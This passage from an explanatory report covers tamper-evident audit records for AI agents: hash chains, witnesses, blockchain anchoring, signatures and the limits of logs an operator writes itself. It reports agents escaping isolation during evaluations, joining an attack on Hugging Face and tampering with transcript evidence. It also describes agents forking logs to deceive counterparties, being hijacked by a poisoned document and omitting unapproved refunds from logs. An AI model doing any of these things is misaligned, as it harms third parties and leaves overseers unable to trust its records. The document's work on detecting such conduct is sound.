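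The lock applies to one version of a file, so someone may still be able to upload a new version under the same name. A careless reader would then see only the new one. Auditors should list all versions and compare their dates.

The operator also has to choose the lock period carefully, because it cannot be shortened later. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Anything logged by mistake, such as a customer's password, will stay in the log until the lock expires, which can take seven years.

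### Signed digest files and trust in the provider

Amazon's CloudTrail service records the requests that people and programs make to a customer's cloud account. If the customer switches on integrity checking, CloudTrail also produces a digest file every hour. The digest lists the SHA-256 hash of each log file delivered in that hour and includes the signature of the previous digest. CloudTrail signs each digest with a private key that the customer does not have. If someone edits or deletes a log file, the log files no longer match the digest, and if someone deletes a digest, the chain of signatures breaks. CloudTrail produces a digest even for an hour without any activity, so a lack of activity cannot explain a missing digest.

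CloudTrail could show that someone tried to delete the shop's refund log or change its permissions. If the agent sent a refund request to an outside payment company, the request would not go through Amazon's systems and CloudTrail would not show the refund, so the shop still needs its own audit records.

These services protect outsiders well against an operator who wants to change a few old records. They protect less well against one willing to lose everything in the account, because an Amazon customer can delete locked files before their locks expire by closing the whole account. A regulator who expects a dispute should therefore ask for a copy of the records early.

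The outsider also has to trust the provider. Amazon's software enforces the lock, and Amazon holds the key that signs the digests, so it could in principle replace both a log and its digests. It has little reason to do this for a shop's refund agent, and discovery would badly damage its business. These are much weaker reasons to trust a cloud provider that runs the AI system itself, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do. Their audit servers may be physically separate from their agents, but the same company controls both, so an outsider would need a checkpoint of the log that someone else holds.

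## Who outside the operator can vouch that the log was not rewritten?

An external audit server offers little protection if the operator also runs it. For example, a shop that runs both its refund agent and its audit server can rewrite a record in both places. It can also fork the log, keeping two versions and showing them to different readers. To detect such tampering, someone outside the shop needs evidence of what the log contained earlier or of what the shop showed other people.

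### A log with two versions

Suppose the shop pays the customer €620 for the scratched wardrobe, then claims €740 from an insurer that covers delivery damage. The customer sees the true log, but the shop prepares a version for the insurer in which r3, the supervisor's approval, gives the amount as €740. The table shows the hash chain of each version, again with invented four-character values.

| Chain value after | Customer's version | Insurer's version |
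|---|---|---|
| r1 (request for €740) | 7b1e | 7b1e |
| r2 (refusal) | e04c | e04c |
| r3 (approval) | 1fa8, for €620 | 52d0, for €740 |
| r4 (crash) | d977 | a3f6 |

Record r4 is the same in both versions, but its chain value differs because r3's does. When they recompute the chain, the insurer gets a3f6 and the customer gets d977, and each value matches the log that party received. If the shop uses Merkle trees, every inclusion proof works against the root of its version, and consistency proofs keep working as long as the shop adds new records to both versions. The signatures are valid too, since the shop made all of them.

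The two readers can detect the fraud only by comparing their latest values. If the shop signed both values, the comparison also proves that the shop is responsible, because a log can have only one value after its fourth record and only the shop has its private key.

AI agents could deceive each other in the same way. Tulpa's *Witness Service*, the documentation for a service that records agents' audit events, describes an agent that keeps two hash chains and shows each counterparty a different history.

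### Customers and auditors who keep checkpoints

The simplest remedy is for the shop to send a signed checkpoint every hour to anyone who may later want to check its log, such as its insurer. Each checkpoint contains only the number of records, the latest hash and a signature. That takes about 100 bytes, so a year of checkpoints takes up less than a megabyte. If the shop rewrites an old record next month, the insurer can show that the log no longer matches the checkpoints. The signature also prevents the insurer from inventing a checkpoint to discredit the shop.

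An insurer that keeps its own checkpoints doesn't have to trust anyone else, but a customer who relies on an auditor's copy has to trust the auditor to produce it. The operator may be paying that auditor.

The shop can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last checkpoint. Checkpoints also don't reveal a fork by themselves, since each reader holds checkpoints of the version the shop showed them. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, lists gossip among the remedies for forked logs. In gossip, readers pass on the checkpoints they have seen, so that one of them eventually sees two that conflict. For this to work, readers must know about each other, and the shop's customer and its insurer probably don't.

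### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority confirms that a piece of data existed at a given time. Under the usual protocol, RFC 3161, the operator sends only the hash of its latest checkpoint, so the authority never sees the records. The authority signs the hash together with the current time and returns the result. The reader has to trust that the authority's clock is right, that it doesn't backdate timestamps, and that nobody has stolen its key.

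Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed practical methods of digital timestamping in 1991, wanted to reduce the need to trust the timestamping service. Their company later printed a weekly hash covering all its timestamps in *The New York Times*. To backdate a document, the company would have had to replace the copies of the newspaper in every library.

Timestamps are good evidence against late rewriting, because a shop that rewrites its log in December can't get a stamp dated 12 November. They do not prevent forks, because the authority stamps any hash it receives. The shop can have both versions stamped on the same morning and later produce whichever one suits the reader.

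### Public transparency logs

Making a log public makes it harder to hide a second version of it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers specified in 2013 to help protect websites. Browsers accept identity certificates from many issuing companies, and if one of them issues a false certificate for a bank's site, the bank might otherwise never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers enter their certificates in public, append-only logs, where the bank can search for its own name.

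Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extended the idea to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published their architecture, known as SCITT, as a proposed standard in June 2026. Its examples come from software supply chains, but the shop could use it for checkpoints as follows:

1. The shop signs its latest checkpoint.
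2. It sends the signed checkpoint to a transparency service that another organisation runs. The service verifies the signature and applies its published rules for admission.
3. The service adds the checkpoint to its own log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains it.
4. The shop passes the checkpoint and the receipt to the insurer, who can check both without contacting the service.

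The insurer has to trust the key of at least one service that issued a receipt. The shop can register the same checkpoint with several services, which makes it more likely that each reader will trust one of them.

A receipt shows that the service logged this checkpoint, but the shop may have registered others. It could submit d977 and a3f6 as separate statements and obtain a valid receipt for each. To catch this, the insurer has to look up everything the shop has registered. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that issuers may register only some of their statements. They advise readers to reject any statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust.

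### Witnesses

The transparency service could fork its own log, so readers also need a check on the service. A witness is an outside party that stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log's operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new log begins with all of the old one. The shop could also ask witnesses to sign the checkpoints of its own audit trail. Once a witness has signed d977, the shop can't get that witness to sign a3f6, because no valid proof connects the two.

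According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows. Showing that everyone sees the same log takes several, because the operator could show different versions to different witnesses. Readers therefore require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before they trust a checkpoint. The witness signature specification *tlog cosignature* describes this check as a way to prevent forks, which are conflicting versions of the same log.

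A larger quorum makes it harder for the shop to pass off both versions. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. The shop then needs six signatures, three for each version, so at least one witness has to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If readers require four signatures, the shop needs eight, and at least three witnesses have to be dishonest. In general, with M witnesses and a quorum of N, a successful fork takes at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses. A larger quorum is also easier to disrupt, because with four of five required, new checkpoints won't get enough signatures if two witnesses are offline at once. The 2N − M minimum holds only if all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the customer and the insurer trust entirely different witnesses, the shop can show a different version to each.

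The witnesses also have to be independent of one another. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small hardware devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, which trusted custodians keep in different places so that it is harder to coerce or break into many of them at once. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network and puts its own reputation behind it. A reader who worries that this team might make a mistake or come under pressure should count the 15 devices as one witness. transparency.dev also describes the network as one witness in terms of reputation.

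Few witnesses were ready for serious use in 2026. In April, Google offered best-effort witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists several that the network operator runs for free as a courtesy, including a testing witness that it plans to support until the end of 2029. An organization that must keep its logs for seven years would want a firmer commitment.

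Witnesses don't read the records. If the supervisor's approval is false in every copy of the log, they will sign the checkpoint anyway.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log of AI agents' identities that records when a platform creates, suspends or retires an agent. The platform runs the log, signs every entry and is the only party allowed to submit one. Hood correctly argues that agents therefore cannot forge their own trails, but this doesn't help a customer who suspects the platform. An outside witness is optional, and Hood defers the rules for witnesses to a future version.

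The draft also contains a circular dependency. The log entry for a new agent must contain the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its founding document, but that document must contain the receipt for the log entry before the platform computes the hash. Hood also wrongly states that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires cryptographically verifiable records. The draft was due to expire on 27 November 2026.

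### Anchoring in a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, with no single owner. Changing a settled entry would take collusion among a large share of those computers. Anyone can pay a fee to add data, so the operator can publish the hash of its log there. Readers then don't have to trust a particular company or auditor, only that the network keeps running and doesn't reverse settled entries.

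Brömme (2026) argues in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* for anchoring AI agents' records this way, citing a 2026 incident. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents got past their isolation, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Anchoring a transcript's hash before such an edit would have made the edit detectable.

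According to Brömme, an anchor proves only that a record existed in a certain form no later than the time of the anchor. The event may have happened much earlier, and the order of anchors on the blockchain may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events. A compromised logger could also suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme suggests anchoring payments, approvals and other high-impact events immediately and batching the rest, but tests none of this.

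### The Agent Flight Recorder experiments

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder, which publishes one 32-byte hash on a blockchain for each batch of events. They started with plain JSON logging and added one layer of protection at a time to see what each contributes. The events came from a program that imitated an agent making up to 10,000 calls to eight kinds of tool. The table gives the results for 10,000 events.

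| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 0% | 0% |
| Adding structured fields, in CBOR | 6.0 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 0% | 0% |
| Adding a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 77 microseconds | 90% | 0% |
| Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 100% | 0% |
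| Adding blockchain anchoring | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 100% | 100% |

The recorder is fast enough for any agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. The 30-millisecond delay occurs once every 100 events, when the recorder closes a batch and signs the transaction. A finished product could do this in the background. Records grew from 272 to 512 bytes, mostly because of the extra fields. The full system added about 14 microseconds per event in replays of five real SWE-agent runs, but those runs contained only 38 events in total and no approvals or delegations.

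The detection rates depend on where the log was altered. The team tested each kind of tampering at ten places, including the last two records. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those of the final record because no later record could expose the change. An edit at a random place among 10,000 records would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the final one, but an intruder covering their tracks is likely to care most about the latest records. The chain caught every reordering, and no configuration raised a false alarm.

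The 90 per cent figure also applies only to a careless forger, since one who recomputed the later hashes could change an entry at any position without breaking the chain. The claim about forks is stronger. The team anchored one version of the log, wrote a second version with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the anchored hashes. None of the ten forks matched. This result follows almost directly from how hashes work, and the test assumed that the log's reader knew which anchors were genuine.

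Each recorder publishes its anchors from a particular blockchain account. If that account anchors two hashes for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But readers learn from the operator which account to check, so a dishonest operator could give the customer one account and the insurer another, and anchor a different version of the log from each. To prevent this, readers need to get the account from a common source, such as a contract or a public register.

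### The cost of anchoring

Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network to measure how much computation each used, then estimated what 100,000 events would cost at assumed prices. The table compares Ethereum with a second-layer chain, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk.

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors, at one event a second | Ethereum | Second-layer chain |
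|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An operator pays for each anchor, so it can save money by anchoring less often, but this gives an intruder or a dishonest operator longer to rewrite records before the next anchor fixes them. At the assumed prices, anchoring the shop's 200,000 daily records in batches of 100 would cost about $4.59 a day on the second-layer chain. Anchoring once an hour would cost about six cents a day on that chain and about $165 a day on Ethereum. Fees on both change constantly. Many second-layer chains also depend on a single company to order transactions, although users can usually bypass it by submitting transactions directly to Ethereum.

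### Searching the records

The team also planted failures in three invented incidents and searched for them. In one, a poisoned document had tricked an agent into a harmful action. A text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only the relevant one. A search of the plain log for delegated actions returned 13 matches, again with one relevant. The improvement came from the structured fields, since the results were just as good before the team added any cryptography. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, and a company with a mature logging system would already have something better than a plain-text log.

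In the third incident, two companies disputed whether an agent had permission to act. Every configuration contained the answer, but in this comparison only the anchored log let an outsider verify it without trusting either company.

### What an anchor leaves unprotected

An anchor contains no records. If the operator loses its log files and has no other copy, the blockchain will show that a log existed but not what was in it. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the attacking agents' logs after the 2026 intrusion, and anchors would not have recovered the rest.

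An operator can also delay an anchor while it decides what to write, or blame the delay on a network outage. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having someone monitor whether anchors arrive on schedule. This means relying on a watcher again, although anyone can do the job. Because a public record is of little use if nobody checks it, they also propose that operators deposit money for whoever proves tampering to claim.

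The log does not contain tool calls that bypass the recorder or messages that agents exchange by other routes. Nothing within a batch shows that these events are missing.

### When a cheaper witness is enough

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that many operators don't need a blockchain. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two companies have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. They think a public blockchain is worth its cost when the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral. They argue for this comparison but did not measure the alternatives.

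Most companies that let their agents deal with each other already have a contract, so they can name a witness by adding one clause. The shop and its insurer could agree that an accounting firm will receive an hourly checkpoint and send a copy to both. This exposes a fork the same day, costs almost nothing, and gives them someone to call if a checkpoint doesn't arrive. With a blockchain, the parties would still have to agree on which account is authoritative, who stores the records, and when each side may see them.

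The blockchain has a clearer advantage when agents' operators have no prior relationship. If a travel agent's software books a room through an AI agent it found a minute earlier, the two operators have had no chance to agree on a witness. The blockchain is also useful when a dispute may arise years later, because any company chosen as the witness could have closed by then.

*AIVS* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, proposes evidence files that anyone can check without contacting a server, a blockchain or an authority. Checking such a file can reveal later changes by someone who doesn't have the operator's key, but it can't rule out that the operator made a second file with different contents.

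### Witnesses for sale

Companies have begun to sell these services. Brian Kuan's free program halo-record writes an AI agent's actions to a hash chain and can send a witness the number of records and the latest hash. An operator can run its own witness, but that will not convince its customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness. He told Help Net Security that vendors volunteer for a log they cannot edit "because it closes deals". A customer's security team can check the log instead of relying on the vendor's account of what the agent did.

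A witness can expose the deletion of a record if it received a checkpoint before the deletion, but it can't detect that a record was never written. The program's documentation, *halo-record*, overstates what a witness can do. It says an event can be hidden by deleting its record and rebuilding the chain, or by never writing the record, and presents the witness as the remedy for both.

Other sellers also have an interest in making the danger sound large and their remedy sound complete. OriginStamp, which sells blockchain timestamps, argues that agents' logs need external anchoring. Vibe Agent Making's *Hosted Chain of Consciousness* advertises a service that anchors agents' logs with independent timestamp authorities and calls the result "tamper-proof". The argument for an outside witness is sound even when a seller makes it, but buyers should ask whether emailing a checkpoint to their insurer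 for free would do the same job.

Certification may create more demand. AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which links certification to insurance. Drata announced in July, in *New Framework Support* (2026), that its compliance software would support the standard. AIUC, auditors and software firms such as Drata all stand to gain if customers start to insist on it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, recommends that financial firms keep auditable records of agents' actions. It uses a refund agent as an example and cites the company's own standard for each control.

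Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logs. An April 2026 copy of the rule, in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, makes logging mandatory but lists tamper evidence only among supplemental measures that a company "may include", though the standard may have changed since then. In the April version, the typical proof of tamper evidence is a screenshot or document that the company under review produces itself, for example one showing that it has switched on write-once storage. A customer who wants better evidence can ask who outside the company holds its checkpoints, get one directly from that holder, and compare it with the log.

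## Can the record show who acted, so that they cannot deny it?

An outside witness can confirm that nobody has changed the refund log since November, but the supervisor might still deny having approved the €620 refund, or the payment company might say the request never arrived. Non-repudiation requires evidence strong enough to refute such denials.

### Origin and receipt

The Common Criteria distinguishes non-repudiation of origin, which stops a sender from successfully denying that they sent a message, from non-repudiation of receipt, which stops a recipient from successfully denying that they received it. A product may produce the evidence for every message or only on request. The shop should choose evidence for every message, because nobody knows in advance which refund will be disputed.

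ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020) treats origin as two acts that a sender might deny, creating a message's content and sending it. The distinction matters for AI agents because the model creates the refund request and the harness sends it. The standard also covers evidence that a delivery service accepted a message and evidence that it delivered the message.

Proving that a message was received is harder than proving who sent it, because the best evidence of receipt has to come from the party that may later deny it. If the payment company never signs an acknowledgement, the shop can prove only that it prepared a signed request. The shop can treat a request as undelivered until a signed acknowledgement arrives, or send it through a third party that records the handover.

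### Shared keys and signatures

If the shop and the payment company share a key for authentication codes, either of them can create a valid code for a €740 request, so the code can't prove to a judge which of them did.

Shared keys can still show who acted if neither side of the dispute holds them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Non-repudiation* (2010) relies on a trusted third party, usually online during the exchange, to prevent both false denials and false accusations. The third party makes the code with its own key and later confirms it.

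A digital signature avoids this dependence if only the shop had the private key and there is reliable evidence of when the shop signed. Otherwise the shop can say that someone stole the key and then used it to sign.

Official definitions of non-repudiation differ in strength. A NIST security control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, took an action. One definition in NIST's glossary is weaker, describing a signature service that helps determine whether a given entity signed a message. The weaker definition is more accurate because a signature identifies a key, and other evidence has to connect that key to someone.

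### Who is the party when software acts?

At least five parties could have caused the refund agent's €740 request, and a signature can identify only some of them.

| Party | Its part in the refund | Can a signature identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Wrote the request and chose the amount | No, because it should hold no key |
| The harness | Sent the request | Yes, if it has its own key |
| The operator | Ran the harness and set its limits | Yes, if a certificate ties the key to the company |
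| The person who delegated the task | Gave the agent its authority | Only if that person approved through a system outside the harness |
| Another agent | Passed on instructions | Only if its own harness signed them |

The model's lack of a key is deliberate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft on how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission, forbids giving a language model access to an agent's credentials, because a malicious message could trick the model into revealing them. Bu (2026), in *Re*, a mailing-list message about the draft, adds that after a malicious message has confused the part of the agent that plans, a separate component that uses the credentials can still enforce a narrow policy.

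The signature on an agent's action therefore comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model. It can show that the shop's harness sent a request for €740, but not whether the model wrote that amount or the harness changed it. The model's provider could settle this by signing each reply.

In February, NIST (2026) asked for public comments on the identity, auditing and non-repudiation of AI agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, one question was how to maintain accountability when a person has approved an agent's action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses.

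### A definition of agent non-repudiation

The most precise definition of non-repudiation for AI agents comes from a proposal about scientific fraud. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) argue that researchers should submit signed records tying a paper's numbers to the computation that produced them, and then extend the idea to agents.

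The definition begins with a rule that designates which actions need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes and the creation of sub-agents. For each such action, the record must bind together three things:

- the identity of the agent that acted
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the action's place in the order of the session

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, should be able to deny or alter any of the three without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. The definition also has a completeness condition, which requires each designated action to be recorded before it takes effect. Instructing the agent to log its own actions does not satisfy this condition, because a fault could let it act without logging.

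Suppose the supervisor approves €620, and the refund agent creates a sub-agent and instructs it to pay that sum. The sub-agent requests €740 instead. Under the definition, one entry ties the refund agent to the €620 instruction, and a later entry ties the sub-agent to the €740 request. Nobody can later attribute the mistake to the refund agent without invalidating the record, so the shop's engineers know to investigate the sub-agent.

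The definition does not fully cover this example. It requires only agents' identities, so the supervisor's approval appears only if the shop also designates approvals. It also requires the entry to exist before the payment takes effect, so the payment's result needs a second entry.

The problem is larger if the second agent belongs to the payment company, because the shop's record then covers only what the shop's agent sent. The company can still claim that it received an instruction to pay €740, and the shop needs a signed acknowledgement from the company that the instruction was for €620 to refute this.

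Keita and Homan built a program, K-Veritas, that follows their definition. An attestation server signs an opening record that lists the designated actions. A recording hook then adds each action to a hash chain, and the server signs the last value when the session closes. The server receives only hashes, which protects private data but means it cannot check whether an entry is true. As described, the server does not sign the chain between the opening and the close, so someone who controls the machine could rebuild the chain before the session ends. An agent that runs for weeks would need the server to sign the chain during the session as well.

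Keita and Homan acknowledge that a software-only recorder cannot withstand an attacker who controls the operating system. The operator usually has that control, so K-Veritas gives weaker protection against a dishonest operator than the definition requires.

### Delegation tokens

To connect an agent's action to a person, the record must include evidence that the person authorized the agent. This evidence can be a delegation token, a short-lived credential stating that a particular agent may do certain things for a particular person. Many web services already use such tokens under the OAuth 2.0 standard, for example when a printing site fetches someone's photos from another service without learning their password.

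Kasselman and colleagues apply OAuth to agents. At the shop, it would work like this:

1. The supervisor signs in to the authorization server, the machine that issues permissions, and approves the access that the refund agent wants.
2. The server gives the agent a one-time code.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for a token.
4. The agent presents the token to the payment tool, which checks that it is valid and covers the request.

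The token names the agent in one field and the supervisor in another, so the payment tool can log both. If the agent needs a service that trusts a different authorization server, it can exchange its token for one from that server. An API key, which is a fixed password for software, is much weaker evidence of who acted, because anyone with a copy can use it and it does not identify the user. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

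A token may still be too broad, since one that permits "refunds" covers €740 as well as €620. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. Each token is tied to the details of one transaction, including the amount, so a thief who finds it in a log file cannot reuse it for a larger sum. But if the agent asked for €740 at the start, the transaction token will correctly contain €740, so the shop also needs to put the order number and the approved amount in the supervisor's original grant.

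### A click in the agent's window is not a grant

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own interface. When the supervisor clicks "Allow", the harness records that supervisor-17 approved the action, and that record is the only evidence of the click.

Kasselman and colleagues state that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie each one to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send a notification to the supervisor's phone, which the agent does not control, and issue the grant only after the supervisor accepts. Kasselman and colleagues concede that confirmations in the middle of a task may need further design work. In Zhao's email example, the firm had a logged confirmation but no grant, so under this rule the confirmation alone did not constitute authorization.

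Kasselman and colleagues call their overall model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It has more institutional support than the proposed formats for agents' audit records, because an IETF working group has adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still a work in progress.

AIMS also requires tamper-evident logs with a minimum set of fields, including the agent, the person who delegated the task, the action and the decision. Zhao points out that the minimum leaves out the action's arguments. A log could therefore record that supervisor-17 authorised a refund, but not the amount, and still meet the minimum.

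Tokens also expire, often within minutes, and an auditor may arrive a year later. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, observes that the authorisation decision leaves no lasting signed record. The draft proposes a "permit", which commits to a hash of the request before the agent sends it. A second record contains the hash of what the agent sent. If the supervisor's grant led to a permit for €620 but the agent sent a request for €740, the two hashes would differ.

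Munoz works for a company that has implemented the idea. Its software does not yet fill in the field for the person who delegated the task, so its permits would show that the refund agent had permission but not that supervisor-17 gave it. The hash also covers only the body of the request, so an operator has to add a separate signature to protect the destination address.

### Who should hold the signing key?

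Keita and Homan argue that researchers must not hold the key that signs their own results, because they could then sign anything. For the same reason, an operator that might want to rewrite its log must not hold the key that signs it. But a signature is evidence mainly against the party that made it. If only an outside service signs the refund request, the shop can say that the service or its software invented the request. To deny a request it signed itself, the shop has to explain how someone else got its key.

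The shop should therefore sign what it sends, and someone else should sign what they received. The table compares the possible signers.

| Holder of the key | What the signature supports | Who could still forge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | This harness sent this request | The operator, or an intruder on the machine |
| A gateway or payment tool | This request arrived | Whoever runs the gateway |
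| The authorization server | This person granted this permission | The server's administrators |
| A governance platform | This agent existed and was active at the time | The platform |
| An outside attestation service | The record had this form when the service signed | The service, or a thief with its key |

In AGTP-LOG, Hood's proposed log of agents' identities, the governance platform that creates and manages the agents holds the key, and the agents never do. The log could show that the refund agent was active at 10:58 on 12 November, which would help if someone claimed that the shop had already retired it, but it would not contain the refund. An agent's identifier is also public, so anyone can copy it into a request, and the certificate that ties the identifier to a secure connection is optional.

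For a payment, the best combination is probably a request signed by the harness, a grant signed by the authorization server and a receipt signed by the payment company. Anyone who disputes all three has to claim that all three keys were compromised. The combination is persuasive only if different people control the keys. If the harness and the authorization server both run in the shop's cloud account, one administrator may be able to use both keys.

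The 1999 edition of the Common Criteria describes signing stored data as a way to accept responsibility for its authenticity. Operators should therefore be aware that signing a whole archive means vouching for every record in it, including records of what customers and other companies did. If a customer or company denies an action, its own signature is much better evidence against it than the operator's.

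### How a denial can still succeed

**Stolen and shared keys.** If ten copies of the refund agent share one key, a signature cannot show which copy acted. If an engineer also has the key, the signature cannot show that an agent acted at all. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials and suggest keeping private keys in protected hardware. This makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder on the machine may still be able to use the hardware to sign.

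A shop that regrets a refund can falsely claim that someone stole its key, or even publish the key so that anyone could have signed. Each party should have to report a stolen key promptly, and the contract should state who bears the loss until it does.

Someone who steals an attestation service's signing key can produce valid evidence for events that never happened. Keita and Homan suggest changing keys regularly, having independent auditors check the service and spreading the work among several services. Until someone discovers the theft, though, an honest operator may be unable to disprove a forged record.

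A signer can backdate a signature by putting a false date in the document. In 2016 the browser maker Mozilla found that the certificate company WoSign had put December 2015 dates on certificates it issued in 2016, which avoided a ban on an outdated hash function. Someone who steals a key can do the same to make a new signature look older than the theft. An outside timestamp prevents this, and it also stops the key's owner from disowning signatures timestamped before the theft.

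A genuine signature doesn't prove that the signer saw what they were signing. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve the transfer, and the hackers had altered the web page they used to do so. The page displayed a routine transaction, but the approvers' genuine signatures authorized one that gave the hackers control of a wallet.

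A malicious or faulty harness could do the same to the shop's supervisor by displaying €620 while requesting approval for €740. The safest remedy is for the authorization server to display the order and the amount on a separate device and store exactly what it displayed. A supervisor who approves 300 refunds a day may still approve this one without reading it, and Zhao notes that the records cannot show what the approver understood.

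### What a signature proves in court

Cryptography can show that a particular key signed a particular record. Contract, negligence and consumer law determine whether the shop has to pay for the agent's mistake. ISO/IEC's 2020 standard does not cover settling disputes, and it states that non-repudiation depends on an agreed security policy and the legal environment.

In the European Union, the eIDAS Regulation prevents courts from rejecting an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. A "qualified" signature, which requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a natural person can sign under the regulation, so companies use electronic seals instead. Courts presume that data with a qualified seal are intact and come from the company named. They similarly presume that the time shown by a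 qualified timestamp is accurate. Since 2024, the regulation has also provided for qualified electronic ledgers, whose records courts presume to be intact and in the right order.

The other side can try to rebut any of these presumptions. They do not cover keys made by ordinary logging software, so a party relying on such a log has to persuade the court that the log is reliable. The regulation has no category for a signature by an AI agent, so the refund agent's key could at most produce the shop's seal.

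American federal courts have accepted written certification for some machine records since December 2017. A qualified person can certify that a system produces accurate results, or that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. No witness then has to be called to authenticate the record, but the other side may still argue that its contents are wrong. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, which other law determines.

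Operators have had little success blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger submitted a screenshot as evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

Trusting machine records too readily is also dangerous. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using figures from Horizon, an accounting system with serious faults. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the managers had little means of obtaining any. Staff at Fujitsu, the system's supplier, could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge. If the shop's harness can write approvals in supervisor-17's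 name, the supervisor may need to prove that an approval was not theirs, and will need access to the authorization server's records to do so.

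## Does an unaltered record show everything that happened?

A log can pass every integrity check and still omit a refund. Suppose the shop's harness sends three refunds but records only two. Both records have valid signatures, and the hash chain has no gap because the harness never added the third refund to it. The insurer's checkpoint also matches, since it covers only the records the harness wrote.

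### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that careful reading cannot make up for actions missing from a record. In the proof, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes and signs its own records and may omit actions, though Zhao assumes for simplicity that it never invents any.

Suppose the shop claims that a supervisor approved every refund above €500 in November. An auditor who has only the shop's log must allow for two versions of that month:

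- The agent sent refunds A and B, both with approval, and logged both.
- The agent sent A and B with approval and logged them, but also sent refund C without approval and left it out.

The log is the same in both versions, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. Any rule for reading the log therefore gives the same answer in both, so an answer of "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them. The only answer that is correct in both is that the log is not enough to determine whether the claim is true.

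This reasoning applies to any log that only the audited party writes, because the party could always have left out one more violation. Signatures and outside checkpoints make no difference, since refund C changes none of the entries they protect. The reasoning also applies to approvals, because if the agent's own log is the only evidence that a supervisor clicked "approve", the agent could have written the same log in a month when nobody clicked.

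The proof sets a high standard because it requires a rule that is never wrong. Financial auditors usually accept reasonable assurance, and Zhao leaves out the sampling and judgements about importance that they rely on. A log is still some evidence when the operator has no reason to lie, but it is much weaker evidence after an expensive accident, when the operator does.

The proof also assumes that the audited party can leave out an action without any independent record showing it. An operator that wants outsiders to believe its log therefore has to ensure that an independent record would show any action the log leaves out.

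### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao considers a claim auditable only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log. For claims that every action followed a policy, there are three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
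- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every action, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

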